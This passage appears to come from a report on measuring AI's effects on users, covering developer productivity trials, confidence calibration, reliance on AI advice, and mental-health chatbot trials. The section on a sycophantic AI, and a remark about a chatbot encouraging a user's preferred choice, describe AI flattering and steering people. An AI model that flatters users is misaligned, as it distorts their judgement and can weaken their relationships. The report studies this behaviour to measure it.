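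Becker and colleagues labelled what the developers were doing in 74 screen recordings. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could explain their estimates if easier work also feels quicker. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on that point. If the work did take less effort, the developers benefited in a way that a measure of time leaves out.

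Developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the size of the task, when they could use AI. Counting lines would have shown a large gain in output in the same trial that found a slowdown. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks before random assignment, so that nobody could look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into three.

The trial is better evidence that people can misjudge AI's effect than that AI slows programmers down. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were old, large and had strict quality standards, which left AI less room to help. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. It also estimated that, if effects vary between settings as much as they do in medicine and economics, repeat trials could find that developers using AI take anywhere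 from 55% less time to 193% more.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

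METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

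Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and saves no time on the rest. The true saving is 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer leaves three of the tasks that AI would halve out of the experiment, the measured saving is 2 hours out of 14, or 14%.

METR therefore thinks the second experiment probably understates the benefit, and that developers were getting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before. That is plausible, but it assumes the developers held back the tasks AI would have helped with most, and in the first trial their expectations about AI had been wrong. A reanalysis gives METR's view some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, against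 6% across all tasks. Developers could apparently predict to some extent where AI would help, even if they were poor at predicting how much.

### Three times as fast, but not three times as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

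Trials usually report a change in time, while surveys usually report speed as a multiple, so it helps to convert them to the same measure. Someone who works three times as fast needs a third of the time, a saving of 67%.

| Result | Change in time | Speed multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial, forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Early-2025 trial, developers' later estimate | −20% | 1.25 |
| Early-2025 trial, measured | +19% | 0.84 |
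| Late-2025 rerun, returning developers, measured | −18% | 1.22 |
| Late-2025 rerun, new developers, measured | −4% | 1.04 |
| 2026 survey, median self-report | −67% | 3.0 |

We can't subtract the rerun's result from the survey's to get a perception gap, because the survey covered different people, later tools and whatever work they happened to be doing. The survey is good evidence of what technical workers who answer surveys believe. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because knowing about the first trial led them to lower their estimates,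 possibly too far.

Exaggeration explains only part of the difference between speed and value. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates the difference with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document and a *pull request* (a proposed change to a program) each take an hour to write, and the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer can do four documents and eight pull requests in a day.

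There are two ways to calculate how much faster the engineer is now. The old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 4 + 2 = 6, which makes the engineer 33% faster (8/6). The new day's work takes 8 hours and would once have taken 4 + 8 = 12, which makes the engineer 50% faster (12/8). The gain in the value of a day's work normally lies between these two figures. If, for example, the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or about 41%.

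The three figures differ more when AI saves more time on one kind of task. In a second example, a pull request that used to take five hours now takes one, and the gains are 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. Someone who is asked how long this month's work would have taken without AI will probably think of the new tasks and give the largest figure, even if they calculate perfectly. The new tasks can include things that weren't worth doing before, such as making an elaborate interactive chart when a plain one would have been enough. METR calls these Cadillac tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a similar warning about its own estimates of engineers' time savings, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

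METR's ordering assumes that people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly. If they are wrong, as the developers in the first trial were, they may shift time to work that AI slows down. Their day's work could then be worth less than before, even though they report that it is worth more.

METR has since tried a design in which everyone gets AI, so nobody has a reason to avoid the study. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot published in November, randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't switch to easier or flashier work. But the pilot measured the advantage of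 one model over another, and the advantage over no AI could be much larger.

An evaluator can also measure what a whole organisation produces, rather than what individual workers do. In an 11-week study of Anthropic in 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Progress in the company's product is a more direct measure of value than minutes per task. But the study had no control group, so METR had to infer how much AI contributed. Outsiders can't easily check that inference, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration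 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

### Scoring answers and confidence

Some decisions have a right answer that an evaluator can look up, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a contract allows early termination. The simplest measure for these decisions is *accuracy*, the share that people get right.

People also need to know how far to trust their own answers. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis, for example, can order another test. So evaluators ask people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often people are right, and *overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy. A person who is 90% confident on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

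An average can hide a good deal, so evaluators often add the *Brier score*. For each answer, they take the stated probability that it is right, subtract 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result:

90% confident and right: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

90% confident and wrong: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The Brier score is the average of these numbers, and lower is better. Because of the squaring, confident mistakes raise the score the most. The table shows four people who each get six of ten multiple-choice questions right.

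| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | +30 points | 0.33 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 |
| 40% on the six right answers, 90% on the four wrong ones | 0 | 0.54 |
| 90% on the six right answers, 15% on the four wrong ones | 0 | 0.015 |

The last three show no overconfidence, but one of them is most confident when wrong, and another can tell almost perfectly which answers to check. The Brier score distinguishes them. Because it also improves when people get more answers right, an evaluator who wants to know whether AI made people better judges of their own answers should report accuracy and calibration separately.

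In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and then estimate their scores. Participants scored about three points higher than a reference population that had taken the test without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. The three-point gain is only a rough estimate because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

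People can also overestimate their score without overestimating how much the AI helped. Suppose someone scores 13 with AI and would have scored 10 without it, but believes the scores are 17 and 14. They overestimate both scores by 4 points but are right that the AI added 3. To calculate a perception gap, an evaluator therefore has to ask people to estimate both their score with AI and the score they would have got without it.

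People using AI can also be overconfident, but less so than they would have been without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people with little biology training answered hard questions with either several AI models or only the internet. Both groups were far too confident. When people said they were 100% sure, those with AI averaged about 0.45 out of 1 and those without it about 0.35. Above 40% confidence, the AI group consistently scored higher at the same stated confidence. Readers who saw only the AI group's results would have correctly concluded that AI users were badly overconfident, but they might have blamed the AI. Only ten people answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, though, so the size of the difference may not hold for others.

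### Following the AI when it is right

People can err by rejecting an AI's good advice or by accepting its bad advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, so an evaluator needs to measure how often people make each mistake.

Suppose two groups each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them. The trusting group follows 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice, so it gets 76 answers right by following the AI and 2 by rejecting its advice, a total of 78. The sceptical group follows 85% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, so it gets 68 right by following and 14 by rejecting, a total of 82. A company that tracked how often users accepted the AI's answers would see 94 acceptances in the trusting group and 74 in the sceptical group, and would favour the group that made worse decisions.

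The ranking depends on how often the AI is wrong.

| Share of AI answers that are right | Trusting group's score | Sceptical group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53 | 78 |
| 80% | 78 | 82 |
| 95% | 91 | 84 |

Evaluators often plant errors to see who catches them. If they make half the answers wrong, scepticism will look far more valuable than it is with a good AI. They can report the two rates from the test, then calculate the score for the error rate users face. An average score also treats all errors alike, but a hospital might prefer the sceptical group even with the better AI if the few wrong answers could kill someone.

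Recording people's answers before they see the AI's advice helps distinguish those who relied on it from those who already had the same answer. But committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to change it, and real users often ask the AI before they have formed a view.

Explanations may not help people spot bad advice, because a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

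Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same with chatbot answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and so did explanations that contradicted themselves, which gave readers a visible reason for doubt.

The length and wording of an explanation also affect how much people trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge from an AI's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. People trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to sound unsure where the model's internal probabilities were low, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This only works if those probabilities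 are a good guide to accuracy. If the model gave a wrong answer a high probability, the explanation would sound confident and readers would have no warning of the error.

### Good medical advice that doesn't reach the patient

These measures apply once the AI has given an answer that the user can accept or reject. In a real conversation, the user first has to describe the problem, and the advice can go wrong at that step.

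Bean and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

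When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Part of the loss occurred because people often left out symptoms that the model needed. Another part occurred after the models replied. They mentioned a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, but often as one of several suggestions, and many people didn't include it in their final answer. An evaluator would have expected a very large benefit if they had tested only the model, and would have missed the people who never received the right advice if they had measured only reliance.

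The models were from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing details. Participants were also only imagining an illness, and someone who really had the headache could describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to. Neither limitation makes testing the model alone a good way to predict how patients will do.

### Better briefs from an assistant that people liked less

Much office work has no right answer but can still be better or worse. Kewenig and colleagues faced this problem in their experiment on workers writing professional briefs with AI. Workers who first had to state their goal and break down the task wrote better briefs but found the AI less helpful.

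The researchers used a second AI to score every brief on seven qualities, such as the strength of its argument and whether its proposals were feasible. In a first attempt, the scores were sensitive to layout. Workers who had the planning panels also used more headings, so they would have earned extra points for looking organised. The researchers stripped out all the formatting and had the briefs scored again. They also had people rate 117 of the briefs in their original form, and the panel group's lead was wider in these ratings than in the AI's scores. Because the AI and the human raters have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

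The workers then wrote a second brief without the panels. Those who had used the panels earlier still wrote better briefs, by 0.21 standard deviations, and took no longer than the others. Their instructions to the AI were also clearer and more detailed. The panels had made the first brief more tiring and left these workers feeling less in control of it. They gave the AI low ratings straight afterwards, before they had benefited on the second brief. A company that relied on those ratings would probably have removed the panels.

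### Choices without an answer key

Suppose a man with a worn knee asks a chatbot whether to have an operation or try an exercise programme first. The answer depends on how much he minds pain, risk and time off work, so nobody can mark his choice as right or wrong.

Medical researchers have long evaluated *patient decision aids*, the booklets, videos and websites that set out treatment options. They usually measure whether patients understood their options and chose in line with what mattered to them, rather than whether they chose the best treatment. *Decision Aids for People Facing Health Treatment or Screening Decisions* (Stacey and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 trials of these aids with more than 100,000 participants. The measures in these trials would also work for a chatbot, though each can mislead.

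*Knowledge of the options* is the easiest measure to collect. An evaluator might give the man a short quiz on how many people still have pain a year after the operation and how long recovery takes. In Stacey and colleagues' review, decision aids raised knowledge by about 12 points out of 100. But the man could pass the quiz and ignore everything in it when he chooses. An evaluator who takes the questions from the chatbot's answers will also unintentionally bias the quiz against people who learned equally useful facts from a doctor.

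*Fit between values and choice* is closer to what we want to know. The man rates how much he cares about relief from pain, avoiding surgery and getting back to work, and researchers check whether his choice matches his ratings. A well-known version by Marteau, Dormandy and Michie (2001) counts a choice as informed only if the person also knows the relevant facts. People who used decision aids were about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.

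It is hard to decide when to ask the man about his values. If he rates them before the chat, he may not yet know what the operation involves, and he could change his mind for good reasons. If he rates them afterwards, he may adjust them to justify what he has already chosen. A chatbot that takes his side could make this worse by suggesting values that suit the plan he came in with, and his choice would then seem to match his values very well. Evaluators can ask both times and, when the answers differ, read the conversation to see whether he learned a fact or only received encouragement.

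Measuring *follow-through* means checking after a few months whether people did what they decided. If the man chose exercise and never began, the conversation may have left him with a plan that did not suit his life. Or he may have lost his job, or found that the programme had a long waiting list. Abandoning a plan can also be the right decision, for instance if the plan is failing.

*Regret* may be the least informative of the four, though it seems the most natural to ask about. The usual scale, which Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003, has five statements, including one about whether the person would make the same choice again. The answers depend heavily on luck. Baron and Hershey showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people judge the same decision to be worse when it turns out badly. The man also can't see how his knee would be if he had chosen differently.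 A chatbot that gave him persuasive reasons for his choice could reduce his regret without improving the choice.

Stacey and colleagues found that people who had used decision aids knew more and chose more in line with their values than people who had not, but found no clear difference in regret. An evaluator who had asked only about regret would have concluded that decision aids do nothing. With a persuasive chatbot, the same evaluator could wrongly see a benefit if people felt less regret but their knowledge and the fit with their values did not improve. If that happened in a randomised trial, the chatbot would most likely have made people more comfortable with their decisions without making the decisions better.

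## Measuring whether users' lives go better

Suppose the man with the worn knee understands his options, chooses exercise because he wants to avoid surgery, and sticks with it. A year later he may still be lonely and sleep badly. People ask chatbots for help with these problems too, and companies sell apps that they say will make people happier, so some evaluators have to find out whether users' lives go better.

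To measure whether users' lives go better, evaluators have to consider what users say, unlike when they mark a test, because how a person feels is part of how well their life is going. But they can ask everyone in a trial "How is your life going?" instead of asking users "Did the AI help you?" They should ask this before any question that mentions the AI, so that people's opinion of the chatbot doesn't affect their answers.

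### What a wellbeing score covers

Researchers usually measure how people's lives are going with a standard questionnaire. In *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program*, Foran, Kubb and colleagues (2024) tested a wellness chatbot with the WHO-5, a World Health Organization scale. People rate how often each of five statements, such as "My daily life has been filled with things that interest me", was true over the past two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Researchers add up the answers and multiply by four, so someone who answers 3 throughout scores 60 out of 100. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are similar questionnaires for symptoms of depression and anxiety, but on these, higher scores mean worse symptoms.

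These scales are *validated*, meaning researchers have checked, for example, that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, and that scores differ between people with and without a diagnosis. Validation doesn't stop people from giving polite answers, and it can't show what caused a change.

The WHO-5 covers the previous two weeks. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister fills it in an hour after her chat, nearly all of that period came before the chat, so any change in her score would mostly come from her new mood colouring her memory. To find out whether the chat calmed her, an evaluator should ask how she feels right now, and then use the WHO-5 at least two weeks later.

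If an evaluator asks users how they feel only once, the result can depend on the week. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, sent women in Mexico a weekly message asking them to pick a happy, neutral or sad emoji. In the first week, women with access to a mental health app were 10 percentage points more likely to pick the happy emoji than women without it. The difference grew to about 20 points in weeks four to six and then shrank.

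### When people change their standards

Suppose a man rates his social life 7 out of 10, joins a choir, and rates it 6 a few months later, though he now sees more friends than before. In the choir he has seen how close friends can be, so he expects more before he gives a 7. Psychologists call this *response shift*. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described three forms of it in 1999. People may change how they use the scale, as this man does. They may change their priorities, like a new parent who stops caring about promotion. Or they may redefine what they are rating, like a patient who comes to see acceptance as part of health.

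A control group accounts for shifts in how people rate their lives that happen to everyone, but not for those the AI causes. An app that teaches people to notice their moods might lead them to report more bad ones. A chatbot that is always patient might make friends seem impatient by comparison.

Evaluators can try to correct for this by asking people afterwards to rate their starting point again by their present standards. But this relies on memory, and people who have put effort into a course may remember their start as worse than it was. Evaluators can also ask chatbot users and the control group to rate the life of the same imaginary person. If the chatbot users give a lower rating, their standards have probably risen. A third option is to ask about things that depend less on personal standards, such as hours slept or evenings spent with friends.

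The man in the choir has more friends but is less satisfied with them. Whether he is worse off depends on what wellbeing is.

### Three accounts of a better life

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) divides accounts of what makes a life go well into three kinds, and philosophers still use this division. On *hedonic* accounts, a life goes better when it contains more pleasant experience and less unpleasant experience. On *desire-based* accounts, it goes better when people get what they want. On *objective* accounts, some things, such as friendship, health and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

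Suppose the chatbot comforts the woman so well that she stops minding the quarrel, and she and her sister never speak again. Her evenings are more pleasant, so a hedonist would count this as an improvement, at least so far. On desire-based accounts, it counts against the outcome if she wanted her sister back and didn't get that, but defenders of these accounts disagree about how to judge her case if the chatbot also talked her out of wanting it. On most objective accounts, she has lost a valuable relationship even if she never misses it.

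| Account | What would count as improvement for her | What an evaluator could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | Calmer, more pleasant weeks | Her mood, several times a week |
| Desire-based | Getting what she wanted, such as a reconciliation | Goals she wrote down before the chat, and whether she reached them |
| Objective | A close relationship, good health, a true view of the quarrel | Contact with her sister, sleep, the sister's own account |

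An evaluator should report results that bear on each of these accounts and doesn't have to choose between them. Many questionnaires mix them. For example, on the Flourishing Scale, which Foran and colleagues also used, people judge for themselves whether they have relationships, competence and purpose, which are on most lists of objective goods.

### Advice on personal problems against a chat about hobbies

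The UK AI Security Institute tested whether AI advice on personal problems improves wellbeing (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The study recruited 2,302 adults who broadly represented the UK population. Participants filled in wellbeing questionnaires, chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models.

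Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine versions of the conversation. In eight of them, people discussed a problem within their topic. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the AI's instructions stressed safety, whether the AI gave specific or general advice, and whether it could see the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked with the AI about a hobby or interest.

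About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. Giving the AI personal details raised this share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. The AI also made suggestions to people who discussed a hobby, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those. These are people's own reports, which nobody checked against what they had done.

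The researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had discussed a problem and people who had discussed a hobby gave equal ratings. In both groups, people who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. If the researchers had asked only people who had discussed a problem, the higher ratings from those who followed the advice could have been mistaken for evidence that the AI was good at solving problems.

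To measure improvement, Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into a single score. Straight after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 (95% interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). If the score has the usual scaling, these differences are in standard deviations, and both are small. Luettgau and colleagues think talking about hobbies briefly cheered people up, so the advice group may have scored lower than the hobby group at first without feeling worse than before they started.

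Both groups talked to an AI, so we can't use the trial to compare AI advice with no AI. Wellbeing was back near its starting level in both groups by the follow-up, which is some evidence against a lasting benefit from either conversation. But we don't know whether wellbeing would have risen or fallen without the conversations.

The averages do not seem to have hidden a group who were harmed. In every condition, about 6% to 8% of participants moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety. However, a filter blocked potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and a single conversation provides little evidence about people in crisis or people who talk to a chatbot every night.

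### Why people who followed the advice did better

By the follow-up, people who had followed advice about a problem had gained 0.11 more in wellbeing than people who had ignored it. This difference doesn't show that the advice worked, because people were randomly assigned to conversations but chose for themselves whether to follow the advice. People who are ready to change something may both take advice and improve without it. Someone having a good fortnight also has more energy for following advice, and someone who wants to please the researchers may report both that they followed it and that they feel better.

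Two results support this caution. People who had followed advice about a hobby were also ahead, by 0.17. And in both groups, the people who later followed the advice were already ahead immediately after the conversation, so following it can't have caused that early lead.

The effect of personal details is better evidence, because the study randomly assigned whether the AI could see them. People whose AI had their details scored 0.05 higher on wellbeing at the follow-up than people whose AI did not, though no higher than the hobby group. The details also raised the share who followed the advice by about 4 percentage points. If these extra followers accounted for the whole gain, each would have had to gain about 1.2 (0.05 divided by 0.04), over ten times the gap between followers and non-followers. More likely, the details made the conversation itself less upsetting, as Luettgau and colleagues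 suggest, or some of the difference was due to chance.

Researchers could test whether following advice helps by sending reminders to a random half of participants and comparing everyone who got reminders with everyone who did not.

### Apps compared with waiting

Angelucci and colleagues tested longer, more structured help. They recruited 1,964 women in Mexico with at least mild psychological distress and gave a random half free access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI trained in CBT techniques, a mood diary and guided exercises. The other women got access after six months.

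Over the six months, women with the app scored 0.29 standard deviations better on an index of mental health than women waiting for it. Half of the women with the app had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 62% of those waiting. Economists and mental health experts had predicted less than half that benefit.

The researchers checked whether some of the reported benefit was politeness. They told a random subset of women what the study expected to find, and this did not increase the app's apparent effect. The effect was also no larger among women who tended to give socially approved answers. Women with the app slept about ten minutes longer, based on the bedtimes and waking times they reported, and missed 16% fewer days of work. These are still self-reports, but people are less likely to misreport their bedtime to please a researcher than to say they feel better.

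These checks make politeness an unlikely explanation. They can't show whether the AI was the part that mattered, or whether the other women would have done more for themselves if they hadn't been expecting an app.

The women used the app for only about four hours in total, and fewer than 10% were still using it after six months, yet much of the benefit remained. A company that judged the app by continued use would have thought it was failing. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the women kept up habits they had learned early on, such as sleep routines.

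In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the Flourish app with a waiting list among 486 American students. After six weeks, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings, and they reported less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging. The app had no reliable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Many of the gains were only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested more than a dozen outcomes, so some may be due to chance.

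Part of the app's benefit was preventing a decline. Mindfulness, for example, fell over the term among students waiting for the app but stayed level among students who had it. A before-and-after survey of users alone would have shown no change in mindfulness and missed this benefit.

Three of the six authors work for or advise the company behind Flourish. They acknowledge that attention, or a wish to please, could explain some of the results, because the trial had no active control. In the app's defence, they point out that 58% of users described better wellbeing when asked what using it was like. But that is felt benefit, which an app offering only attention could also have produced.

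### The same chatbot against different comparisons

Foran and colleagues did use an active control. They randomly assigned 1,345 adults to either Zenny, a chatbot that followed a fixed script, or links to free wellness websites. On the WHO-5, the chatbot group gained 5.9 points in about a month and the website group gained 5.6. Without the website group, Zenny would have looked effective. Both sets of materials may have helped, or people may have joined when they felt low and then recovered. Only 42% of participants completed the follow-up, so even the similarity between the groups is uncertain.

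Zenny was no better than the websites, but within the chatbot group, more satisfied users had improved more. People who felt better for any reason may just have given Zenny some of the credit, so this correlation doesn't prove that satisfaction measures benefit, though a company could easily present it that way.

More recent trials have tested generative chatbots, which compose their own replies. The best known is Therabot, from Dartmouth College in the United States. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a waiting list among 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Users rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) announced significant symptom improvements. After eight weeks, depression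 scores had fallen by 7.9 points among depressed users and by 4.2 among depressed people on the waiting list, so more than half of the users' improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot. The remaining difference is large, but it might have been smaller if the comparison group had received another form of support. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, so users had human oversight as well as the chatbot.

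A chatbot's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. Trials with two comparison groups show this most clearly, because the chatbot stays the same. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. Compared with no intervention, the therapy chatbot reduced depression on the PHQ-9 by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. The therapy chatbot's maker could truthfully advertise the 0.47, but the trial provides no evidence of any extra benefit for someone who already has ChatGPT. The trial was a small pilot, and neither chatbot had a reliable effect on wellbeing or on a second measure of depression.

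Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, report the most favourable result. They assigned 995 distressed students in Israel to a conversational AI, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On the WHO-5, the AI group improved by 9.2 points more than the waiting list and 5.7 points more than the therapy groups. The AI also reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, but group therapy did no better than the waiting list on that measure, so the result doesn't show that AI would outperform an effective therapist.

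Two trials used the same course material and varied the AI. In one, described in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave 540 adults either a chatbot app or a digital workbook with the same exercises. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but anxiety and depression improved about as much in both groups. Most of the researchers worked for the app's maker and had reason to favor the app, so bias is less likely to explain the lack of a difference.

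In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) compared an AI with something close to a sham AI. They gave Japanese adults an online CBT course in which an animated character responded to what they wrote. In one version, software analysed the text and chose sympathetic or helpful replies. In the other, the character made neutral remarks such as "Uh-huh". Participants knew only that the course used "the latest technology". Those with the AI took part more regularly than those with the neutral character but were no less depressed afterwards. When everyone assigned to each group was included, neither version did better than a waiting list. The AI was an older kind that selected from stored past responses, so a current chatbot might do better.

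| Trial | Comparison | Advantage of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Angelucci and colleagues | Access six months later | 0.29 standard deviations in mental health |
| Kuta and colleagues | No intervention | 0.47 standard deviations in depression |
| Shoshani and colleagues | Waiting list | 9.2 points in wellbeing |
| So and colleagues | Waiting list | None in depression |
| Shoshani and colleagues | Group therapy | 5.7 points in wellbeing |
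| Foran and colleagues | Wellness websites | None in wellbeing |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Workbook with the same exercises | None in depression or anxiety |
| Kuta and colleagues | Ordinary ChatGPT | None in depression |
| So and colleagues | Same course without AI | None in depression |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Hobby chat with the same AI | None in wellbeing after two to three weeks |

The rows differ in participants, tools and length, so the comparison can't explain every difference between them. "None" means the researchers found no reliable difference, and the smaller trials could have missed one. Still, an AI that only matches a good workbook could be worth offering if many people would never open the workbook.

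Some trials can't contribute to such a table. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared a generative version of the chatbot Woebot with a scripted one. The trial measured users' satisfaction, their bond with the chatbot and how much they used it, but not whether their symptoms improved.

### Feeling more and more understood

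Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment with sycophantic AI tracked whether people felt helped over repeated conversations. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, many of which involved a questionable plan, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Although the AI remembered nothing between conversations, people felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, so a company tracking this feeling would have seen its product appear to improve every week. The feeling started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one.

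When people feel understood by friends or family, they also tend to do better in other ways, such as being more willing to admit they might be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such benefits from the sycophantic AI, but its users felt no better understood by other people than users of the neutral AI did, they were no humbler about their opinions, and their general mood was no better.

Users of the sycophantic AI spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral AI did, so their lower satisfaction with their social lives could be a response shift. Both groups felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic AI, compared with 0.56 points for users of the neutral AI. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends.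 The size of the gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, but the gap was not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups.

If their explanation is right, the friends may not have changed. A hedonist would still count the lower satisfaction as a loss. On an objective account, the loss would come later, if people began to neglect their friends, and three weeks may be too short to detect that. Most of these comparisons are also between two kinds of AI, so they measure the added effect of flattery, not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

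### Loneliness and dependence over four weeks

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a 28-day trial that randomly assigned people to talk with ChatGPT about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. People were also randomly assigned to type, speak with a neutral ChatGPT voice or speak with a more expressive one. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report results for 981 people in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and *emotional dependence*, which includes feeling distress when separated from the chatbot. An evaluator needs to measure dependence separately from user ratings, because people who depend on a chatbot may well rate it highly.

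Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether it caused either change. They note that holidays or the season might have.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels of each. But people largely chose how long to chat, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might be lonelier and chat more because of the breakup. The same problem arises with the people who followed advice, except that here it may make the AI look worse than it is.

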